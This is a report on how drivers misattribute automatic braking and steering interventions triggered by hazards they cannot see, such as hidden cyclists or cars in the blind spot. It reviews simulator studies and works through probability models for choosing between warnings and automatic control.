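# Explaining automated interventions when the machine perceives what the human operator cannot

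## When a machine knows more than its operator

Driver assistance systems use cameras, radar and radio messages to find hazards on the road, and a growing number can find ones the driver cannot see. Such a system may show a symbol, sound a chime, brake or stiffen the steering. The driver notices the response but has to infer its cause, and may infer it wrongly. The same problem arises in aircraft, so this report uses "operator" for anyone who drives, flies or supervises the machine. The interface is everything that conveys information from the machine to the operator. *How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) includes the feel of the pedals and the motion of the vehicle in the interface. By that definition, a jolt of the brakes is a message, though it conveys very little information.

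A car approaches a crossing at 50 km/h. A van standing on the right hides a cyclist who is riding towards the car's path. The driver sees an empty lane and another car some way ahead. The cyclist's electric bicycle broadcasts its position by radio, and the car's computer predicts a collision and applies the brakes. The driver cannot see the reason for the braking and could easily blame the car ahead. That would be a misattribution, a belief that something other than the real trigger made the machine act.

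Zimmermann, Llatser and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases*, simulated a car that behaves much like this. V2X, short for vehicle-to-everything, is radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or pedestrians' devices. In their design a V2X message alone can trigger only a partial brake of 4 m/s², less than half the 9 m/s² of full emergency braking, because V2X data do not yet meet the safety requirements for anything stronger. Full braking waits until the car's own sensors detect the cyclist. The partial brake comes on when the predicted collision is at most 2 seconds away and the remaining distance has shrunk to the stopping distance:

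x = v²/2a + av/2j − a³/24j² + vδ

Here v is the speed, a the deceleration, j the rate at which the deceleration builds up and δ the delay before the brakes take effect. With the simulation's values, a car at 50 km/h needs about 26 m to stop and starts braking 1.9 seconds before it would reach the collision point. At 30 km/h it needs 10 m and starts braking 1.2 seconds before.

One of the simulated layouts has a building 4.2 m to the side of the car's path and 2.7 m short of the bicycle's. By simple geometry, a driver doing 50 km/h would be able to see a cyclist doing 15 km/h only from roughly 1.2 seconds before their paths meet. The driver would feel the brakes about 0.7 seconds before the cyclist came into view.

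Across 4,175 simulated cases, ordinary emergency braking with a camera and one radar avoided 62% of crashes. Adding the partial brake raised this to 100%, or 99% with a limit of 1.5 seconds. These are best-case figures, since the simulation left out false activations, errors in the reported positions, and drivers who interfere. The proposed system lets the driver cancel the braking with the accelerator or by steering around the danger, so a driver who mistakes it for a fault can undo it.

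### How the machine comes to perceive more

The cyclist is a hidden hazard, a danger that the machine has detected or received a report of but that the operator cannot currently perceive. Drivers miss hazards for several reasons, and looking at the road would let them confirm the hazard in only some cases.

Parked vehicles and buildings block both cameras and the driver's view. Radio signals get past them, and radar sometimes does by bouncing off surfaces. *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that locates two parked cars in a camera image, then traces radar reflections off them to a pedestrian in the gap. On a test site, with the sensor car 7 m from the centre of the crossing, the radar detected a lone pedestrian 1.4 seconds before any part of the body appeared to the front camera. With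 two pedestrians, the lead fell to between 0.5 and 1.0 seconds. Until the pedestrian appears, a driver can look straight at the right spot and see nothing. Standard tests sometimes leave more time to react. In one Euro NCAP scenario described in *CarlaNCAP* (2025), the obstruction hides a cyclist until 17 m before the crossing point, a distance that takes about four seconds at 15 km/h.

**In darkness or fog.** *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Viktor and Kiss, 2026) reports that thermal cameras detect body heat and need no light, and that radar works well in bad weather, while rain and fog degrade ordinary cameras and lidar (ranging by laser). The driver can confirm the hazard only once the headlights reach it or the fog thins. Night-vision systems, reviewed in *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers*, shorten the wait by showing the infrared picture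 on a screen. But the machine does not always have the advantage at night. In trials reported in *The crash reduction potential of automatic emergency braking systems*, cars using low beams barely slowed when approaching a bicycle from behind.

A queue of traffic beyond a bend or over a crest is out of range for both the driver and the car's own sensors. Autocar's *The VW ‘swarm’ tech used by two million cars that spots danger* reports that Volkswagen has fitted more than two million cars with radios that exchange warnings over 800 m. Together with the company's Travel Assist, the radio could slow a car for a queue not yet in sight. A car travelling at 100 km/h takes 29 seconds to cover 800 m, so the driver may wait a long time to see the queue, but the car also has ample time to explain why it is slowing.

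Rear and side sensors cover directions in which the driver is not looking. *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) gives the example of a driver who begins to change lanes just after one car has passed and misses a faster one coming up behind. A driver who knew to glance in the mirror would see the danger at once. Cyclists are in a similar position. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) presents a rear-facing bicycle camera that detects overtaking vehicles an average of 2.44 seconds before they pass.

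**Reported by radio.** This case overlaps with the blocked and distant ones, but here the car's own sensors may have registered nothing. The report may come from another vehicle, roadside equipment, or a device that the vulnerable person carries. *Now your Volvo can talk to other cars* (Jervis, 2026) describes a system of the first kind. Kia and Hyundai's experimental Vision Pulse locates phones and tags within 100 m by timing radio pulses, according to Tech Digest's *Kia and Hyundai Unveil ‘Vision Pulse’ to eliminate road blind spots* (2026). Whether the driver can confirm such a report depends on where the object is and whether it is still there. A tagged pedestrian who stays behind a wall, for example, never comes into view. Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication is still relatively uncommon in consumer vehicles, according to New Atlas' *Canyon’s new ebike puts serious V2X safety smarts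 on 2 wheels*.

**In plain sight but unnoticed.** The forward camera and radar detect something the driver could see but has missed. This is probably the most common gap. Inagaki cites a large 1979 American accident study whose in-depth team identified recognition errors, such as inattention and distraction, as definite causes more often than decision errors (41.4% against 28.6%). This gap is also the easiest to close, because the driver only has to look up.

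Sometimes the operator knows more than the machine. In *Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction* (Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether pedestrians meant to cross when the automated system could not reliably determine this.

### One jolt, three possible reasons

A car may brake or chime because it has detected a hazard, as with the cyclist. It may also act on a possible hazard, one that nobody has detected but the scene makes plausible, such as a pedestrian who might step out from behind the van. Or the reason may be the machine's own limits. An automated system may issue a request to intervene, a call for the driver to take over, when it can no longer detect the lane markings or reaches the end of the roads it can handle.

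The driver should respond differently to each of these reasons. If the car has detected a cyclist, the driver should let it brake. If there is a possible hazard, the driver should look carefully and slow down. If the system has reached a limit, the driver should take the wheel immediately. The road may be empty in that case, and a driver who searches it for an obstacle loses time needed to take over. Carsten and Martens therefore recommend that a system which needs the driver back should indicate that it cannot cope and why, and give a countdown to the takeover. The cars they reviewed fell well short of this. When automated steering dropped out at a system limit, some sounded a tone, some did so only if the driver's hands were off the wheel, and some only changed an icon.

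Drivers often experience automatic braking they cannot explain. In a Norwegian web survey, *Phantom braking in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, over 70% of 3,415 respondents reported at least one episode of "phantom braking". The survey went to nearly 25,000 drivers, and those who had experienced phantom braking may have been more likely to respond. Drivers also cannot tell from memory whether the car braked for nothing or for something they could not see, so some of the reported episodes may have been responses to real hazards.

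### From information to intervention

Braking is the last resort among several forms of assistance. Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which the government, carmakers and universities began in 1991, sorted these into six forms. The project worked on onboard sensors up to 2000. In its third phase, from 2001 to 2005, it added communication between vehicles and between vehicles and the road, because onboard sensors could miss hazards outside the driver's field of view or barely within it. Inagaki lists the six forms, and the right-hand column here applies each to the cyclist behind the van.

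| Form of assistance | Purpose | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Perception enhancement | Helps the driver perceive the surroundings | A screen shows the road behind the van |
| Workload reduction | Reduces fatigue or frees attention | Cruise control keeps the gap to the car ahead |
| Presentation of information | Supports a decision | An icon shows that cyclists use the crossing |
| Arousing attention | Points the driver to a potential risk | A soft tone sounds on the right |
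| Warning | Urges the driver to act | A chime and a brake symbol appear |
| Accident avoidance control | Acts when the driver does nothing or too little | The car brakes |

The first two forms apply in normal driving, and the other four apply when there may be a hazard. The important difference is between the last two, because a warning leaves the action to the driver, while an intervention is a control action that the machine starts on its own.

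In the project's sequence, the machine warns the driver and takes over if the driver fails to respond adequately. Failure to respond is a reasonable sign of trouble when the hazard is in plain sight, but a poor one when a van hides it, because an alert driver who sees an empty lane also does nothing. There may also be too little time to warn the driver first. Inagaki's own experimental system skips the warning and acts directly if little time remains, and the partial brake that Zimmermann and colleagues propose works within the last two seconds.

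In the project, the driver is still responsible for safety and should be able to override the system. That makes sense only if the driver can follow what the system is doing. Drawing on his earlier work, Inagaki requires the interface to make it easy for the human to share the machine's awareness of the situation, recognise its intent, understand the rationale of its judgement, and perceive the limits of its abilities. In the crossing example, the driver would understand that a cyclist is coming, that the car is going to stop, that it predicts a collision, and that it detects the cyclist only by radio. The first requirement is unusually hard to meet when the hazard is hidden, because the driver learns of the cyclist only through the interface and has nothing to compare that information with.

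### What the driver perceives, believes and expects

Three terms from human factors research describe what goes wrong in the driver's mind. The first is situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on. Mica Endsley's standard account divides it into three levels, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises as perception, comprehension and projection. A driver perceives a bicycle at the roadside, comprehends that it is heading for the crossing, and projects that it will reach the lane when the car does. Each level depends on the one before, so even a skilled driver who never perceives the bicycle cannot comprehend where it is heading or project when it will arrive.

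Endsley's list of errors, reproduced in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, separates information that was unavailable, information that was hard to detect (the example given is a visual barrier) and information that the person failed to monitor. Only the last is a lapse of attention. A general alarm may be enough to correct it, but a driver whose view is blocked needs the missing fact. Kridalukmana treats the assistance system as having situation awareness of its own. In these terms, the car and the driver are each aware of different things about the same road, and the car may act on something the driver doesn't know.

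A mental model is the operator's beliefs about what the machine can do and when it will act. Inagaki describes a driver who rests a foot well away from the pedal, assuming that cruise control will handle any braking by the car in front. This driver overestimates the machine, but underestimating it also matters when hazards are hidden. If a driver believes that the car reacts only to things visible through the windscreen, and it reacts to something hidden, the driver will look, find nothing, and reasonably conclude that the system is faulty.

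An automation surprise occurs when a machine does not behave as its operator expects. The concept comes from aviation, and Carsten and Martens distinguish two kinds in driving. In the first, an expected action does not occur, as when the car stays put after the queue ahead has moved off. In the second, which they consider more dangerous, the car does something unexpected, such as speeding up on a motorway exit because it no longer detects a vehicle in front.

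Automation can surprise people without malfunctioning. *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 20 people rode along a Dutch motorway route in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a human driver hidden behind a partition. The passengers watched a video and could look up at a live picture of the road. One recalled harsh braking that they could not explain: "I didn't see any car in front". The route included a scripted sudden slowdown near a speed camera, so the braking may well have had a cause that the passenger could not have guessed. The sample was small, and the passengers had no controls, whereas an equally puzzled driver could have pressed the accelerator.

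### What the driver needs to know, and the time there is

A complete message about the cyclist behind the van would cover what the machine has detected (a cyclist), where it is (on the right, behind the van), why the machine is acting (the paths will cross) and what the driver should do (let the car brake). Few drivers need all four. Someone who has failed to notice a bicycle in the open may need only the direction, and will work out the rest by looking. Wording also matters. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) compared "The car is braking", which repeats what the driver can already feel, with "Obstacle ahead", which gives a cause.

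A driver has little time to take in an explanation before a collision. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method* cites earlier work in which collision warnings come 1 to 2 seconds before an imminent conflict with a cyclist, and in which even an alerted driver needs at least about 1.5 seconds to perceive and react. A two-second warning therefore leaves at most about half a second to spare, and a one-second warning comes too late. Reaction times vary with the task (the same work cites 0.84 seconds as a slow response for cyclists facing an unexpected hazard), but no plausible value leaves time for a sentence of explanation. If the car is already braking, the driver does not have to react, and the message only has to prevent a mistaken override. At that moment there is time for a trigger cue, a brief message that names or locates the trigger. A reason explanation, the fuller statement of why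 the trigger made the machine act, will usually have to wait until the car has stopped.

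## How operators pick the wrong cause

Misattribution can begin when the machine acts and the driver looks for something in the scene to explain the action. Usually the driver can see a plausible cause, such as a car ahead, and settles on the most noticeable one. The driver then responds to it, perhaps by watching the car or steering around it.

Most braking in traffic has a visible cause, so a driver who looks for one will usually find the right one. This fails when the trigger is hidden, because the driver searches only among what they can see and has no reason to keep looking after finding a plausible cause. Visible triggers can also cause confusion. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* that a driver who sees several possible triggers for a request to intervene may hesitate or respond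 wrongly.

### The best guess can be wrong

Bayes' rule shows how far a careful driver could get without help. It gives the probability of a cause once the car has braked:

P(cause | braking) = P(cause and braking) / P(braking)

The numerator is the probability of the cause multiplied by the probability that the car brakes when that cause is present. The denominator is the sum of these products over every possible cause.

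Suppose a car brakes by itself on a city street. The driver can see a car ahead and a pedestrian at the left kerb. The real trigger is a cyclist, also on the left, hidden from the driver by a parked van. The driver knows that vans sometimes hide people and that the system sometimes brakes by mistake.

Suppose the driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the car ahead is a danger and a 90% chance that the system would brake for it. The joint probability is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The same calculation gives 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for the pedestrian and 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045 for a hidden cyclist. The driver assumes 0.01 for a system error. If these are the only explanations and only one can be true, the total is 0.0775, and the cyclist's share is 0.0045/0.0775, or about 6%.

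| Possible cause | Joint probability | After the braking alone | After the cue "left" | After the cue "hidden cyclist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 0.045 | 58% | 9% | 7% |
| Pedestrian at the left kerb | 0.018 | 23% | 65% | 14% |
| Cyclist hidden on the left | 0.0045 | 6% | 16% | 63% |
| System error | 0.01 | 13% | 10% | 16% |

A driver who blames the car ahead is therefore making the best available guess, and would be right 58% of the time under these assumptions.

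The last two columns show how a trigger cue could change the probability of each cause. The driver multiplies each joint probability by the chance of receiving the cue if that cause were the true one, then divides by the sum of the results. For "left", the assumed chances are 0.9 for both the pedestrian and the cyclist, 0.05 for the car ahead and 0.25 for an error. For "hidden cyclist", they are 0.05 for the pedestrian, 0.9 for the cyclist, 0.01 for the car ahead and 0.1 for an error.

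The word "left" makes the car ahead a much less likely trigger, but it raises the pedestrian's probability far more than the cyclist's. Both are on the left, so the cue fits them equally well and the pedestrian remains four times as likely as the cyclist. A driver who hears "left" would look left, see the pedestrian and feel sure that the pedestrian was the trigger. "Hidden cyclist" distinguishes the two, because the driver would be 18 times as likely to hear it if the cyclist were the trigger as if the pedestrian were.

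That result depends heavily on the 0.1 for errors. If the driver believes that more than about 40% of the system's mistakes would come with this message, an error again becomes the most likely explanation. A few false reports of hidden cyclists could raise a driver's estimate that high.

Searching the visible scene more thoroughly does not necessarily help, because ruling out visible causes makes a system error more probable. Suppose the driver rules out both the car ahead and the pedestrian. With no cue, only the cyclist and a system error remain, and the error now has a probability of 69%.

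An attentive driver might also reason that the system usually doesn't intervene when the driver is already dealing with a danger, so braking would suggest something the driver has missed. If the chance of automatic braking for either visible candidate falls from 90% to 10%, the probability of the cyclist rises to 21%, but the probability of an error rises to 47%. A driver who has never thought of a hidden cyclist in effect gives that cause a probability of zero, which multiplication cannot raise. The cue then has to introduce the possibility of a cyclist before it can make that explanation more likely.

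Nobody supposes that drivers do these sums. The example shows only that a wrong answer needs no carelessness or prejudice against the machine.

### Lane changes with a car in the blind spot

The closest experimental evidence comes from the University of Tsukuba in Japan, where researchers put a hidden car beside drivers who wanted to change lanes. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared a spoken or sounded warning, an automatic control action and no support. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

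Ten students aged 21 to 24 drove a moving-base simulator around a 6 km motorway loop at about 80 km/h. As they drove, they added pairs of single-digit numbers aloud, with a new sum every three seconds, a task meant to reduce their awareness of the traffic. At some points a lane closure forced them to change lanes just as a faster car entered their blind spot, where they could find it only by looking carefully over the shoulder. The warning was a voice message. The control action cancelled the driver's steering and kept the car in its lane, a design the researchers call hard protection.

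Drivers, who each faced two such encounters, collided in 13 of 20 encounters without support, 1 of 20 with the warning and 3 of 20 with hard protection. Both reductions were statistically significant. However, every driver did the unsupported runs first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

In another scenario, a fast car cut in ahead of the driver and then braked sharply. Drivers collided 7 times in 20 without support, twice with a warning and never with automatic braking.

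The drivers also rated each system on a ten-point scale. For the lane changes, they rated the warning and hard protection as similarly effective but found hard protection significantly less acceptable. For the car cutting in, they accepted automatic braking as readily as a warning. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) suggests that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but dislike one that stops them doing what they want.

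The two scenarios also differ in whether the driver could see the reason for the intervention, which could explain the ratings. The car that cut in was directly ahead, so the reason for the braking was obvious. The car in the blind spot was out of view, so drivers could see no reason why their steering suddenly had no effect. Inagaki and colleagues concluded that participants accepted interventions as long as no automation surprise was possible. The experiment cannot show whether drivers disliked having their steering blocked or only disliked it when they could not see why.

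A later result complicates both explanations. Itoh and Inagaki (2012), in *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, again tested drivers with a car in the blind spot. This time, hard protection was as acceptable to drivers as a warning or a stiffer steering wheel, and it prevented collisions more effectively than the stiffer wheel. Under some conditions, drivers will evidently accept a strong intervention even when its cause is hidden.

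### Which car did the driver have in mind?

*Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) reports a second experiment, which tested soft protection. The steering wheel stiffens when the driver steers towards the danger, but the driver can still push through. The driver learns from the resistance that something is wrong with the lane change, but not which vehicle is the problem.

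Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* reports the collisions in four of the situations drivers faced, with ten cases for each form of support.

| Traffic in the next lane | No support | Warning | Soft protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car, in the blind spot | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| One car, hard to see | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One car in the blind spot and another visible in the mirror | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One car in the blind spot and another visible far behind | 7 | 0 | 1 |

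In the last two situations, a hidden car was close enough to hit. The column without support shows that drivers collided one time in ten when the car they could see in the mirror was nearby, and seven times in ten when it was far behind. They seem to have judged the gap by the visible car, so when it was nearby they stayed in their lane and avoided the hidden car by luck.

Soft protection prevented most collisions, but two drivers changed lanes despite the heavier wheel and hit the hidden car. In both cases, another car was visible. Itoh suggests that the drivers may have thought the wheel was resisting because of the visible car. If that car seemed far enough away, changing lanes would have looked safe. Itoh concludes that the interface should indicate to the driver which vehicle the support concerns.

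This describes misattribution clearly, but the evidence is only two collisions, and the counts do not measure what the drivers believed. When the second car was visible in the mirror, one in ten drivers without any support also collided, so the collision with support in that condition might have happened anyway.

A related point in the 2008 paper's abstract is that incorrect human reasoning under uncertainty may reduce the benefit of soft protection. The paper criticizes warnings because they sometimes fail to assure safety, but that criticism does not explain why drivers ignored them.

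*To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) goes further and cites the same experiment for the claim that a driver may disregard a warning because of a "reasonable" but wrong interpretation. It does not spell out the interpretation, but a drawing in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* (Inagaki, 2018), a Japanese essay on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, probably shows what Inagaki had in mind. In the drawing, a driver who has been warned not to change lanes sees a car some way behind and decides that it is still far enough away, while another car is in the blind spot.

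The collision counts do not fit this explanation well. No driver who received a warning collided in either situation that combined a hidden car with a visible one. All four collisions after a warning occurred when the hidden car was the only one in the next lane, so those drivers had no distant car to blame. They may have looked in the mirror, seen an empty lane and decided the warning was a mistake, or they may have reacted too late. Itoh's table covers only some of the situations in the experiment, and drivers may have blamed a distant car in one of the others.

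The warnings were correct, whatever the drivers thought. Inagaki and Sheridan note that the simulated computer made no errors about the traffic or the driver's behaviour, so these drivers could not have learned to distrust it from false alarms during the experiment.

Itoh also describes a side mirror that turns to show the blind spot. It helped drivers recognise a hidden vehicle, though he leaves for further studies whether it would stop them blaming the wrong vehicle.

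### When attention is on the wrong car

Even when the trigger for an intervention is in full view, operators can attribute the intervention to something more noticeable. Inagaki's 2008 article gives two lane-change cases that show how this happens.

In one case, a driver pulls out after a car has passed, without noticing the faster one behind it. The assistance system makes the steering wheel slightly heavy to correct the driver's understanding of the traffic. But the driver has just watched a car go by, and might naturally connect the resistance with that car, conclude that the system is slow to register that it has gone, and steer a little harder. Inagaki does not describe this reaction, but he warns that a driver's false assumption can cancel out correct assistance from a system with soft protection.

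In the other case, the driver wants to overtake a slower vehicle and sees two faster cars coming up behind in the next lane. The driver keeps glancing at the side mirror to find a gap. The system infers from these glances that the driver may not be paying full attention to the vehicle ahead, and prepares to brake. If that vehicle slows sharply, the system brakes at once, because a driver looking in the mirror would take longer to notice the danger.

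The driver then feels a hard stop while thinking about the cars behind, and would naturally blame them, especially after starting to move towards their lane. A driver who believed this might steer back to the centre of the lane and release the brake, with the real danger still straight ahead. This reaction is an inference from Inagaki's case, and no experiment has tested it. In the terms of the earlier example, attention changes the starting probabilities, so the cause that seems most likely to the driver may not be the most likely one, though a glance forward would correct the mistake.

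### Searching for a reason takes time

Even a driver who identifies the right cause may do so late. SIP-adus' *Human Factor / Experimental Demonstration / HMI FY2017 Report*, from a Japanese research programme on automated driving, describes a test-track experiment in which 40 people aged 20 to 60 rode in a modified Tesla Model S with their hands on the wheel. A voice asked them to take over without describing the situation that had prompted the request.

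The researchers taught one group of drivers only what the car's signals meant, and showed the other group examples of scenes in which a driver needs to intervene. The second group took longer to start steering, though the researchers had expected it to respond faster, as a simulator experiment had found the year before. They suggest that these drivers might have been considering why the takeover request had come. Drivers in both groups handled the takeover properly.

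The two groups had different kinds of prior knowledge and neither received a cue, so the result does not prove that a cue saves time. The explanation for the delay is a guess, since the researchers report no measure of what the drivers were thinking, but it is plausible. Someone who has learned several reasons for a takeover request has more possibilities to check against the road, and a request that gives no reason does not narrow them down.

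Teaching drivers about such scenes can still help. In a simulator experiment from the same programme, 30 people aged 60 or over had to notice obstacles that the system missed. Those who knew what kinds of scene to expect hit a traffic cone or a cardboard box in 1 of 30 encounters, while the others did so in 8 of 30. The informed drivers had no message to interpret and could use their knowledge directly to watch the road.

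### What follows from a wrong belief

To measure misattribution directly, researchers would have to ask drivers, just after an intervention, which object they thought had caused it. Studies that do this are hard to find. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) comes fairly close, with a comprehension quiz on what an automated vehicle was doing that might have led to an incident, and whether weather, a building or a moving vehicle blocked its view. But the quiz tests whether people understood a driving event and has no questions about what triggered a particular action by the car.

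For now, most of the evidence concerns what drivers do, and researchers have to infer the belief behind it. Four results matter most.

Blaming the wrong cause may lead an operator to make the wrong manoeuvre. In the invented street scene, a driver who blames the car ahead might steer left around it, towards the cyclist. The two collisions under soft protection are the closest thing to a measured case. Itoh counted the collisions, but his claim that the drivers had the wrong car in mind is an interpretation.

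In *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh tested drivers in a simulator with hazards in the next lane, some visible and some in the blind spot. Drivers collided in 27 of 40 cases without assistance. They collided in 10 of 40 with a system that stiffened the wheel but let them override it, and never with one that disconnected the wheel and steered by itself. The difference between the two systems gives some idea of how many collisions result from letting drivers overrule a correct intervention, but not of how many happened because the driver was mistaken about the cause of the intervention.

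Drivers also overrule automation for other reasons. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) studied drivers who take over without any request from the system, in a scenario where an automated car overtakes a parked vehicle while traffic approaches. Sometimes the driver has a good reason. Inagaki imagines a petrol tanker that brakes so suddenly that the driver can only escape by swerving right, just as the car locks the steering because of a vehicle behind on that side. The driver and the machine are each reacting to a different real danger. The driver wonders what is happening, turns the wheel harder and may still hit the tanker. With soft protection, a driver who knew the risk could force the car across.

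A false alarm is a warning or intervention that occurs when there is no hazard. A driver who can see no hazard may judge a correct response to be a false alarm, as the example with two eliminated candidates showed. The four collisions after correct warnings and the Norwegian reports of phantom braking are consistent with this mistake, but neither source compares the driver's judgment with a record of what the car had detected. A later section covers how such judgments affect trust.

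A driver who wrongly blames the car ahead for the braking may conclude that the system brakes early for other cars, and will then expect the wrong thing next time. The available experiments measure only the harm from having a wrong mental model, not whether misattributing an intervention creates one.

The clearest numbers come from Muslim and Itoh. In their first experiment, 48 drivers used systems that could detect a car in the blind spot but not a fast car approaching from further back, or a vehicle ahead that stopped suddenly. Drivers collided in 39 of 96 cases with the system that stiffened the steering wheel and in 43 of 96 with the one that steered automatically. The researchers attributed the collisions largely to drivers overestimating what the systems could do. Collisions fell in the next experiment, when the researchers widened the detection range, but a wider range would prevent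 more collisions even if drivers understood the system no better.

In a third experiment, 42 drivers took part in four training sessions over a month. They had 77 collisions in 168 cases on the first day, without assistance, and 26 on the second, with the system and its manual. After practical training, they had 8 on the third day and none on the fourth. Practice with the same hazards probably helped too, and the experiment had no untrained group for comparison.

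Ordinary drivers get far less practice than this. Inagaki's 2011 chapter points out that emergency braking is so rare that a driver has few chances to observe it and build an accurate mental model. A driver who misreads one intervention may wait years for another that could correct the mistake, and if the driver can't see what triggered that one either, it may only reinforce the mistake.

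## Whether to warn or to act when the operator cannot check

A driver who cannot see a hazard may ignore a correct warning, or may feel the car brake and cancel the braking. A designer choosing between warning and braking needs to know how likely each mistake is and how serious its consequences are. Inagaki and Sheridan model this choice using probabilities, in a form simple enough to work through by hand. The interface affects one term in the model, the driver's response to a warning.

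### A model of warning and braking

In the model's first case, a vehicle ahead may be braking sharply. The situation is either unsafe (U) or safe (S), and the driver is either taking the necessary action (A) or no action (NA). The computer estimates both and can be wrong about either. Quotation marks denote the computer's estimates, so P("U"|U) is the probability that it classifies an unsafe situation as unsafe, and P("U"|S) the probability that it classifies a safe one as unsafe.

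The computer checks the traffic first. If it classifies the situation as safe, it does nothing more. If it classifies the situation as unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking, and it gives a warning or brakes automatically only if it detects no braking. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two checks fail independently, and that the chime and the brakes always work.

When the situation is unsafe and the driver is doing nothing, the probability of preventing an accident is:

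With a warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

With automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

IA is the event that the driver initiates an action when warned. Its probability is at most 1, so a warning cannot prevent more accidents than automatic braking does.

Suppose the computer detects 95% of hazards and correctly recognises 98% of cases in which the driver is doing nothing. Automatic braking then prevents about 93% of the accidents (0.95 × 0.98). If drivers respond to 70% of warnings, warnings prevent about 65% (0.93 × 0.7). Drivers who look up and see no hazard will respond less often, perhaps 40% of the time, while a clear interface might raise the response to 85%. These values are invented, but they illustrate how much the effect of a warning depends on the driver's response.

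| Driver's response to the warning | Prevented by warning | Prevented by braking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (starting assumption) | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 (driver sees no hazard) | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 0.85 (clear interface) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.14 |

Better sensors would improve both warnings and automatic braking. A better interface changes only the warning column, because the driver plays no part in the model once the brakes are on.

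For a warning to work, the driver must notice it, believe it, and then do the right thing in time. If the probabilities of these steps are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.85, the chance that all three happen is 0.40. Making the chime impossible to miss would raise this only to 0.43, whereas a message that convinced the driver nine times in ten would raise it to 0.73. For a hidden hazard, a more convincing warning would therefore probably help more than a louder one.

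Field data on drivers' responses to warnings are easy to misread. In *An investigation of truck drivers' behaviour*, Schindler, Bianchi Piccinini and Decoster (2025) examined logs from Volvo and Renault trucks, including 117 cases at motorway speeds in which the driver had not braked before the collision warning. In almost 96% of these cases the driver began braking while the warning was active, but in 69 of the 117 the driver reacted within half a second, too quickly to be responding to the warning. Those drivers had probably seen the vehicle ahead slow down, which they could not have done if it had been hidden. The trucks logged an event only when the system braked, so the sample also leaves out drivers who responded early enough to make automatic braking unnecessary.

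### The cost of being wrong

If the situation is safe and the driver is rightly doing nothing, the probability of a false alarm is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA), whether the system warns or brakes. But a false warning may make the driver distrust the system, while false braking may cause the vehicle behind to hit the car.

An unnecessary alarm occurs when there is a real hazard but the driver is already braking for it. Its probability is P("U"|U) × P("NA"|A), again the same for both kinds of help. Such alarms should be rare, since a car can easily detect whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal. If one happens, automatic braking may feel only slightly stronger than the driver intended.

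The computer could reduce false alarms by collecting data for longer before it decides. Automatic braking can still work after some delay, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

Inagaki and Sheridan stop at the probabilities, but it takes only one more step to include the costs. Let d be the share of unsafe situations among all those in which the driver is doing nothing, and r the driver's response to a warning. Let C be the harm of a crash, and F the extra harm of false braking compared with a false warning. Braking is the better choice if:

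d × P("U"|U) × (1 − r) × C > (1 − d) × P("U"|S) × F

P("NA"|NA) is on both sides and cancels. The left side doubles when r falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and halves when r rises to 0.85. So the case for braking is stronger if the driver cannot see the hazard, and a good interface weakens it again. However, P("U"|S) may also be higher when only a radio message has reported the hazard, which favours a warning. The partial brake that Zimmermann and colleagues propose for hidden cyclists can be read as an attempt to lower F until braking becomes worthwhile.

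### Stopping a lane change

The model's other case is a driver who is about to do something dangerous, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is approaching. Here the computer checks in the opposite order. It first looks for signs that the driver intends to change lanes, such as frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear.

It can warn the driver, or it can resist the manoeuvre with hard protection, which the driver cannot override, or soft protection, which the driver can. If A now stands for starting the lane change and BO for breaking it off, the probability of preventing an accident is:

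With a warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

With soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

With hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

The Tsukuba simulator experiments isolate the driver's response, because the simulated computer made no errors and the first two terms therefore equal 1. The collision counts for a single car in the blind spot suggest a response of about 0.6 to the warning and close to 1 to the stiff wheel, though ten cases of each are too few for a precise estimate.

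According to the equation, hard protection should have prevented every collision, but three still occurred with it in the earlier Tsukuba experiment. Perhaps the protection came too late or drivers did something unexpected when the wheel stopped working, and the model has no term for either possibility.

If the computer wrongly classifies a clear lane as unsafe, hard protection prevents the driver from changing lanes. Soft protection makes the lane change take some extra effort, and a warning causes only some annoyance. Inagaki and Sheridan expect such errors to persist, because engineers prefer a false alarm to a missed hazard and no single threshold for "unsafe" suits every driver.

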